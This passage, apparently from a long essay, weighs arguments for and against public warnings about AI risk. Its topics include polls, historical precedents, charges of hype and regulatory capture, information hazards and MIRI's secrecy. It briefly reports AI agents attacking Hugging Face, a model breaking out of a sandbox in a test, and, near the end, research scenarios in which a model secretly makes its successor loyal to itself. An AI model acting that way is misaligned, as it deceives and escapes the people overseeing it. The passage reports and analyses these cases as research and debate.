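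In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. A warning could therefore persuade at most another 20% of the public. It may have more influence on which rules people want, or on how much they care about them when they vote. The result doesn't show that fear threatens research budgets, because a person who wants AI rules may also be happy for the government to fund AI research.

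Wording affects the answers too. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. The polling company YouGov had found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on how it described the pause. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. But a majority supported a pause in both surveys, so the support doesn't seem to depend on alarming language.

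An experiment can show the effect of a warning better than a survey comparison can. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and varied the message at random. Legislators engaged more when the email contained a story or expert information than when it was neutral. This suggests that people who talk about AI can get lawmakers' attention, but clicking on a link takes much less commitment than voting for a restrictive law.

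Researchers could test the objection directly by showing some people a warning and others a neutral text about AI, then asking both groups for their views on specific rules and research budgets. They should ask again several weeks later, because the effect of a single message may soon wear off. Experiments on whether warnings distract people from AI's present harms do not test this objection.

### Pinker and Russell on the culture of safety

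According to Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks it is wrong to dwell on AI's dangers, because he trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove every serious one. Engineers already test bridges and aircraft without needing warnings of human extinction, and Pinker expects them to take similar care with AI.

Russell answers that a working safety culture "consists precisely of people pointing to possible failure modes" and then looking for remedies. That culture would no longer exist if everyone relied on it and nobody mentioned a danger. He adds that advanced societies still had the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He believes the basic design of AI is a failure mode, because a machine that pursues a fixed goal can cause harm whenever its makers specify the goal badly.

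Russell is right that someone has to point out failures, but an engineer could do this inside a company without alarming the public. Pinker's objection is therefore more plausible against public campaigns than against safety work. Private warnings may not be enough, however, if the people who hear them have no good reason to act.

The July 2026 attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's decision to leave some runs without its existing safeguards. Outsiders who bear part of the risk can press for precautions only if someone tells them about it.

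### The precedent of recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for riskier experiments.

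Some of what a supporter of silence would fear did happen. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT. Members of Congress proposed several laws. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it.

The lasting damage was small, however. Congress didn't pass any of the bills, Cambridge let the work resume in 1977, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its safety guidelines as evidence of low risk accumulated. Genentech, a company built on the new methods, started in 1976 and went public in 1980. The scientists' openness may have prevented harsher laws, though there is no way to test this.

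AAAI deliberately held its 2009 meeting at Asilomar too. Horvitz and Selman welcomed the symbolism but said the parallel extended only to scientists' social responsibility. The biologists had met during a moratorium and urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving discovery, whereas AI researchers found their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing". That contrast no longer holds, since by 2026 AI companies were pausing training runs and their employees were asking governments for help in slowing down.

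A more important difference is who pays for the research. The National Institutes of Health funded much of the work on DNA and could require grant holders to follow its guidelines. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a funding agency has far less power over them. A quiet agreement among scientists is therefore less likely to work for AI than it was for DNA.

### The precedent of nanotechnology

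Scientists once tried to protect nanotechnology from the field's own frightening predictions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, and warned that some might copy themselves out of control. By the early 2000s, governments were spending heavily on a more modest kind of nanotechnology, the study of very small structures and materials. Baum compares the difference between this research and Drexler's predictions to the difference between everyday AI and predictions of superintelligence.

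The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a leading advocate of nanotechnology funding, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. He said they would need "fingers" to move individual atoms, and that these would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let the atoms go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes already assemble molecules. Smalley told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children" in their exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003.

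Two days after the issue's date, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Congress had supported the field despite seventeen years of warnings about runaway machines. Drexler believed that the field's leaders had sidelined his line of research because they feared its association with danger.

Smalley's technical doubts have held up fairly well so far, since nobody has built a self-replicating machine like the ones people feared. But his strategy would be hard to copy in AI. Nanotechnologists could disown molecular assemblers and keep making better materials, whereas several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build superhuman AI.

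## The charge that warnings are hype or self-interest

Smalley rejected Drexler's warnings mainly on chemical grounds, but many critics of AI warnings question the motives of the people who give them. In September 2026, after Amodei called for pacing and several other chief executives agreed, critics accused them of exaggerating how powerful their products are as a form of advertising. Some said the companies wanted rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Other critics say talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, or frightens people into bad choices and even violence.

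People often make several of these charges at once, but each charge needs different evidence. Sincere warnings could still distract or frighten people, and a company could profit from a true warning.

### Danger as advertising

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 US housing crash, called the proposed slowdown "self-serving". Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;*, a Greek news report, lists his four reasons:

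1. Chatbots will not become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up, and a slowdown favours the companies already in the lead.
3. Companies about to sell shares to the public need publicity, and claiming to be dangerously powerful provides it.
4. If progress slows for reasons the companies can't control, they can present the slowdown as their own choice.

Burry's claim about AGI has nothing to do with motives. If the technology can't become dangerous, the warnings are wrong even if the companies believe them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into another company's systems without being AGI.

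His point about publicity has a precedent. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. The decision attracted much more press coverage than a text generator would normally get. The company released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Warnings about AI's dangers could increase sales or reduce them. A bank, for example, may want a powerful coding agent, but not one that might attack other companies. Burry measures neither effect.

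Burry's explanation that the warnings are self-serving fits opposite behaviour too easily. Anthropic went ahead with plans to sell shares, so its warnings look like publicity. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment", and Burry treats that as cover for a delay. If a company's warnings count as self-serving whether or not it sells shares, its plans for a sale can't be evidence for the charge.

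Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* points out that Anthropic had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and that a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them. Altman's warnings go back further. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

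His later record doesn't fit the advertising charge well either. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a reprint of a *New York Times* guide to the dispute, says he supported regulation in 2023 but had softened by mid-2025. OpenAI was raising $40 billion that year, its largest funding round until then. If he had been warning mainly to attract investors, he would probably have kept warning during that round.

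### Rules that keep rivals out

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared some AI executives to bootleggers, because they would make more money if government rules protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and openly released models. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's image of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. The comparison leaves room for other supporters of AI rules to be sincere, as the Baptists were.

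Andreessen also says Biden administration officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account as evidence of a plan to form a cartel, but cites no other witness or document.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a similar accusation. In January 2026, he asked why people who warn about AI were talking to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*. By September, he was saying that the companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", as *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports.

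David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought they should. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

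Sacks proposed a test. If the companies slowed down by themselves, they would earn goodwill, but if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

The companies then did some of what he asked. OpenAI paused training for 11 days and cancelled a release, and Anthropic postponed its next model. But whether a company slows down doesn't reveal its motives. Sacks himself said that slowing down was good business, because customers prefer predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to lawsuits. And a company that refused to slow down alone might sincerely believe its warnings but fear that a less careful rival would overtake it.

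### Which rules the companies supported

A more informative test is to compare the companies' conduct with what self-interest would predict. If a company issues warnings to protect its position, we would expect it to support rules that mainly burden its rivals and oppose rules that mainly burden itself.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year it endorsed SB 53, a lighter law.

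OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted safety rules to keep out start-ups, but it suggests the company resisted rules that would bind it. Anthropic's support is better evidence of sincerity, but not strong evidence, because SB 53 added little to its work.

Huang's claim about relief from existing laws has some support in OpenAI's case. In 2026, the company backed an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

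The claim is half right about Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that takes Sacks's side, quotes Amodei's remark that government involvement would be helpful "for antitrust reasons". But the column also says that the essay doesn't mention product liability, and not mentioning a law isn't the same as asking for an exemption from it.

OpenAI's leaders have also backed opposite positions on regulation. Brockman founded the political fund Leading the Future with Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. It campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Brockman later joined Altman in asking for common safeguards across the industry. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, or he may want national rules but not the ones these candidates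 propose. Either way, voters have good reason to ask which rules he would support before they trust his call for safeguards.

### Whether rules burden small developers more

Compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small companies than on large ones, which partly supports the charge that AI warnings serve to protect large companies from smaller competitors. Researchers estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that setting up a quality management system, which some providers of high-risk AI would need under the EU's AI Act, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. An expense of €200,000 is 20% of the income of a company that earns €1 million a year, but only 0.002% for one that earns €10 billion.

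Evidence from Europe's data protection law suggests that such burdens can affect a market. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the law took effect. Soon afterwards, the sites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. Google gained share because websites tended to drop smaller suppliers.

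That law applied to companies of every size, whereas the newer laws on frontier AI have thresholds. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a two-person start-up doesn't have to publish a safety plan. A rule that applies to everyone, such as a compulsory audit for any AI product, therefore carries the greatest risk of protecting large companies.

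A threshold can still discourage a company from growing past it. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company just below the threshold might limit its growth, while an established rival could easily afford the expense. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by making the duties increase gradually as a company grows. The laws on frontier AI are too new for economists to have measured their effect on competition.

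The Townhall column argues that audits are a fixed cost that start-ups can't bear, yet it names Meta as the competitor most at risk. By the column's figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a profitable year. Meta could easily afford an audit, but a ban on releasing powerful models openly would be a more serious threat to its strategy. What a rule requires therefore matters more here than the expense of regulation.

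Former Federal Trade Commission official Alvaro Bedoya has a narrower objection, which is that the authorities shouldn't let large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out. His concern would be a good reason to have a regulator set the pace and publish its reasoning, even if the companies' fears are justified.

### People who warned at a cost to themselves

Some people have warned about AI when they had nothing to sell, which suggests that warnings are not only a way to sell it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, has warned about them as a university professor. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back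 former employees' shares.

A speaker who gives up that much is probably sincere, but he may still be wrong. People outside the companies have interests too, and may want donations, book sales, influence or a job at a safety organisation.

The Townhall column applies this suspicion to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped start September's debate. It says the first three accounts to spread his message belong to people whose groups get money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. It adds that Coxon accepted a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

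These ties are worth disclosing, but the column draws too much from them. An investor with such ties might be funding warnings to raise the value of his shares, or he might have invested in a safety-minded company because he was already worried about AI. The column also says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Anthropic's announcement named Tallinn as the leader.

Sacks similarly objects that METR, which Amodei suggested as a possible embedded evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". This matters more than Coxon's scholarship because an evaluator may see evidence that nobody else can check. A regulator could choose the evaluators itself and have two unconnected groups examine the same model.

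### Distraction from present harms

Researchers who study present harms have a different complaint. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models. In 2023, she and three of her co-authors on that paper responded to the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. They argued that it was dangerous to be distracted by imagined futures while companies were already exploiting workers, reproducing biases and concentrating power.

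The same year, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people discuss risk in public, disputes this, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the discussion takes nothing away from other problems.

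Huang also calls fears about human extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). But Gebru wants companies to answer for the harm their systems do now, while Huang says existing laws are enough.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then compared the groups' concerns.

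Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about human extinction. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about present ones. The size of the experiments makes this result more convincing. If about 1,000 people in an experiment saw each kind of headline, a comparison between two groups would usually detect a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation.

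This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that reading about doomsday makes people care less about bias or misinformation. However, participants saw only a few headlines, and years of such coverage might affect them differently.

A survey also can't show how lawmakers and funders divide their attention. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation can't spend the same $1 million on studying both rogue AI and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented social and environmental harms.

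The evidence from institutions is mixed. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. That fits the charge, though the government wanted to concentrate on crime and national security as well as catastrophe. In the United States, warnings about extinction did not stop Congress from acting on a present harm in 2025, when it passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

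Researchers could count hearings, bills and grants on each subject before and after a wave of warnings. They would need to compare totals as well as shares. If a committee went from 10 hearings on AI, all on present harms, to 40, with 15 on present harms, the share on present harms would fall from 100% to 38% even though the committee held five more hearings on them.

### Fear, bad choices and violence

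Huang thinks warnings do harm even when the speaker means well. He called estimates of catastrophe "hurtful," and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports his argument that warnings could scare young people away from college by making them think AI will take their jobs.

This charge treats two kinds of warning as one. A student who gives up on college because of the job market is reacting to forecasts about employment, such as Amodei's warning that AI could replace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Despite such forecasts, undergraduate enrolment in the US rose by about 1% in autumn 2025, although fewer students chose computer science. Whether avoiding a subject is a bad choice also depends on whether the forecast is right, since a correct warning would save the student several years of tuition.

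Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The most serious form of this charge is that fear leads to violence, and a few cases give it some support.

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because it had information that a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group, wanted to harm its staff. No attack followed, and the group said it was committed to nonviolence.

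In April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. They alleged that he was carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity, with the names and addresses of AI executives.

If the allegation is true, it connects the attack to fear of AI much more directly than timing could. Widely reported warnings were appearing almost every week by 2026, so an attack soon after a famous one would show little. But even a written motive doesn't show which warnings influenced him, whether he would otherwise have become violent over something else, or whether AI is dangerous. People who warn about AI still have good reason to condemn violence plainly and to avoid presenting individual executives as enemies who must be stopped by any means.

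### The sceptics' interests

People who accuse AI companies of self-interest often have a stake in the dispute themselves. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that demand for AI chips has raised Nvidia's value to $5.3 trillion. A slowdown could reduce that demand. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Huang wants to sell more chips there.

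When CBS asked why Americans should trust him, Huang said Nvidia's success was "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services". Any AI company could give the same answer when asked why people should trust its warnings.

In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) contrasts Huang's September claim that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030 with his advice a few weeks earlier that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. His tone hardened, but the statements don't contradict each other, because a company can lose control of a system without any risk of ending the world.

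Burry's financial interest is different, because an investor who bets against AI companies can profit if people believe their technology is overrated. In late 2025, his fund reported options that would gain value if shares in Nvidia or the software company Palantir fell. By October 2026 he was hoping for a market crash that would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from selling shares, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026). Sacks and Andreessen have both made careers of investing in technology companies, including start-ups that regulation might slow down.

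Yampolskiy thinks the conflict of interest among AI developers is so clear that any ethics panel would flag it. Following Baum, he adds that experts have motives besides money. Those who take pride in their intelligence may resist the idea of a machine that surpasses them. Researchers who study present harms also have interests at stake, since they compete for grants and attention with those who study catastrophic risks.

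### How much a motive should matter

A reader can use probabilities to estimate how much to discount a warning from a speaker with a motive. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. She also thinks the developer profits from seeming powerful, so it would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.8, which raises her estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

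A tester with nothing to gain might also warn 90% of the time about a dangerous model, but only 20% of the time about a safe one. The same warning would raise her estimate to 33%. Reassurance works the same way. If a chip seller would call the model safe 95% of the time when it was safe and 85% when it was dangerous, his reassurance would lower her estimate only to 9%.

In these examples, a motive makes a statement less informative, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite view. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can ignore its warnings and return to their earlier estimate of the risk. To go below that estimate, they need another reason, such as Burry's prediction that language models will never truly reason.

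A developer's motives can also affect which records it releases. A developer that wants publicity might publish the test in which its model broke out of a sandbox and leave out fifty in which nothing notable happened, so outside researchers should ask for the records of all its tests.

Much of the public argument is about numbers that no records can confirm. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess". Huang is right that a guess doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. But he hasn't published a calculation for his own figure of 0% either, and that figure is harder to defend because it leaves no room for error.

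## Why some people who fear the risk favour silence

Hinton left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers, but other people who share his fears have decided to say less because they think talking could make a disaster more likely. A warning might show someone how to do harm, or inspire ambitious people to build dangerous AI. It might sound so extreme that it drives away potential allies. It might also end up in a future model's training data and teach the model to misbehave.

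### True information that can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. A skilled team that hears of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and proof that something is possible encourages others to try it. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so experts who openly focus on a country's worst weakness save its enemies a long search.

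Bostrom doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. His categories are more useful for deciding what to leave out of a warning than for deciding whether to give one. The claim that people could lose control of AI contains no dangerous details and is hardly new. Publishing a working method for defeating a model's safeguards is more dangerous, because anyone can copy it.

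Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. The British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's dull memoir, and turned it into a bestseller. Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

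### MIRI's private research

The best-known AI safety group to choose secrecy was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

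MIRI was looking for precise concepts to replace researchers' confused ideas about what an aligned AI would be. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether such concepts would also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a programmer knows how large the error in a result could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like this. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a program to recognise a cat, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that do. A discovery like that might make AI more capable years later, in ways nobody could foresee at the time.

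Secrecy also affected how the researchers worked. Soares said that many of them had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of people who had chosen the policy.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction yet, in a field where researchers routinely post their papers publicly online. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems. It also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

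Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Other researchers could learn little from the attempt because they had never seen its details. The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, though, since the problem may have been too hard for anyone.

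The secrecy doesn't seem to have delayed powerful AI either. OpenAI built GPT-3, released in 2020, by enlarging an existing kind of neural network, while MIRI's project was looking for an alternative to that whole approach. Soares had already written in 2018 that if existing methods were close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capability research, so publishing them would be less dangerous.

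In 2023, MIRI began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI didn't announce an end to its 2018 policy, which was compatible with this change because it restricted research results. MIRI's leaders continued to say publicly that AI could kill everyone, so the policy is a poor precedent for keeping quiet about the risk itself.

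### Deciding paper by paper

Other safety researchers decide separately for each result whether to publish it. If an idea would be important for building AGI, some keep it private until someone else publishes it, and only then openly discuss what it means for safety. They reason that if such an idea is right, developers will eventually need it and discover it themselves. The researcher can keep working on the idea in the meantime, but other safety researchers may need it before then.

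Silence also helps only while the dangerous knowledge is still secret. Members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, defended releasing some of their models by arguing that people already knew large language models were possible and improved predictably with size. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public, and researchers could at least use the models to study safety.

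Relying on individual judgement is also risky when several people hold the same secret, because only one of them has to misjudge the danger for it to get out. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten researchers independently discover something that would be harmful to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers would reduce this risk by consulting the others before publishing, or by first showing the result to a few people with experience in security.

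None of this supports hiding the danger from other developers, since teams in the race model took more risks when they underestimated it.

### Whether warnings helped to found the AI companies

The strongest evidence of an attention hazard in AI comes from the origins of the companies that build it. By 2023, Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years warning that AGI could be catastrophic. In February of that year, Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

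In 2010, DeepMind's founders were looking for money when hardly any investors took AGI seriously. They met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's organisation helped to run.

The founders didn't need Yudkowsky to tell them that AGI was possible. Hassabis traces his interest in AI to playing chess and programming games as a boy. His co-founder Shane Legg has credited a book with sparking his, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that rapidly improving computers would overtake people. Legg took the danger seriously, and told Time that he often talked about AGI and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", but he valued those who were comfortable thinking so far ahead. Talk of risk thus helped him recognise people who believed in AGI enough to want to build it.

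Fear of AI played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015, Altman emailed him that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk has said that he helped start OpenAI because he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page cared too little about safety. In 2021, a group including Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly to put more emphasis on safety.

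Warnings therefore helped create at least one of the companies now in the race, and probably brought DeepMind some money and staff. How much this sped up AI is much less clear. Google had its own neural network team by 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. If OpenAI had never existed, someone else would very likely have built large language models, but perhaps months or years later.

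People in the AI safety movement also disagree about whether the result was bad. Some are confident that the world would be better off if OpenAI had never existed. Others would rather see AI development led by companies whose founders worry about AI than by a hedge fund or technology company that doesn't. Both views depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

The argument for silence was stronger in 2010 than it is now. At that time, a warning could draw the attention of one of the few rich people willing to pay for AGI. Investors already put huge sums into AI, so they hardly need another warning to learn that it might be powerful. Governments are a more serious concern, because officials who hear that AI could give one country control over all others may decide to race for it. They have less reason to race if the warning stresses that nobody yet knows how to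 control such an AI than if it dwells on the winner's power.

### Sounding extreme and losing allies

Even people with no secrets to protect may stay quiet to protect their credibility. Bostrom describes a *signaling hazard*, in which speaking about a subject gives people a bad impression of the speaker. Serious academics, for example, may avoid topics that attract cranks. Society suffers if the best researchers neglect an important problem for this reason. If they all stay away, the subject keeps its bad reputation, which gives other researchers the same reason to avoid it.

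The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the fear of losing allies in his 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He wrote that AI developers and safety researchers got along much as oil companies and environmental campaigners would if they belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He saw advantages in this, because leading AI companies employed safety researchers and took their concerns seriously. A public campaign to slow AI could turn those companies and their staff into enemies.

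This was a reasonable worry when the safety movement was small and relied on AI companies for jobs and access to advanced models. But the movement gains little influence from an alliance that lasts only while it keeps quiet about its main concern. Politicians who could regulate the companies also wouldn't hear about that concern from the people who understood it best.

In June 2025, Soares answered such worries in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", which urged people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe about the danger. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously from someone who treats it as a sensible concern than from someone who mentions it with embarrassment. That September, he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times*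 bestseller. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed the book. He was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

MIRI had already been surprised by how well people received blunt warnings in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was. These examples show that people paid attention, though not that they agreed. MIRI was also judging its own campaign, which came just after ChatGPT had made the subject more credible.

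MIRI is unusually blunt in its demands as well as its warnings. It asks outright for the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, although policymakers mostly seek compromise. Campaigners sometimes hope that an extreme demand will make moderate ones look reasonable. In two experiments on climate and animal rights campaigns, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group's agenda was not what increased support for moderate groups. This is a reason to doubt that asking for a shutdown will by itself win support for milder rules.

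One person who commented on MIRI's change of strategy warned that if MIRI tells everyone alignment is extremely hard and researchers then seem to make progress, it could lose so much credibility that people ignore its other warnings, even if the progress turns out to be illusory. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong.

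The reply is right, but people can be candid without sounding like Yudkowsky. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% should say so, without rounding it down to nothing to seem respectable or speaking as if disaster were certain. They can also choose their audience. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, publicly disagreed with its new priorities. She expected technical arguments aimed at regulators, scientific advisers and company decision-makers to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

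The fear that warnings would alienate AI researchers has mostly not come true since 2022. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and many employees of frontier developers signed the 2026 letter on pacing. Some investors and executives did become determined opponents and started to fund campaigns against regulation, but they had money at stake, so gentler language might not have won them over. Better models and the incidents of 2026 may have persuaded more people than any warning did. What worked after 2022 might also have failed in 2010, when many of the people Legg talked to thought AGI was absurd.

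### Warnings as training data

The newest reason for silence concerns the text used to pretrain AI models. If much of the text about AI describes systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, a model playing the part of an AI assistant may predict that the assistant will do the same. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, and it resembles what Bostrom calls a *template hazard*, in which people pick up a bad role model's habits without meaning to.

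*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, which made up about 1% of their training material. These documents, in forms such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

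Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents described situations like those in the main set of questions. The researchers wrote no documents for a second, *held-out* set, to check whether the effect carried over to new situations. Finally, they trained all four models to follow instructions and behave safely, and tested them again. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent.

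| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after further training |
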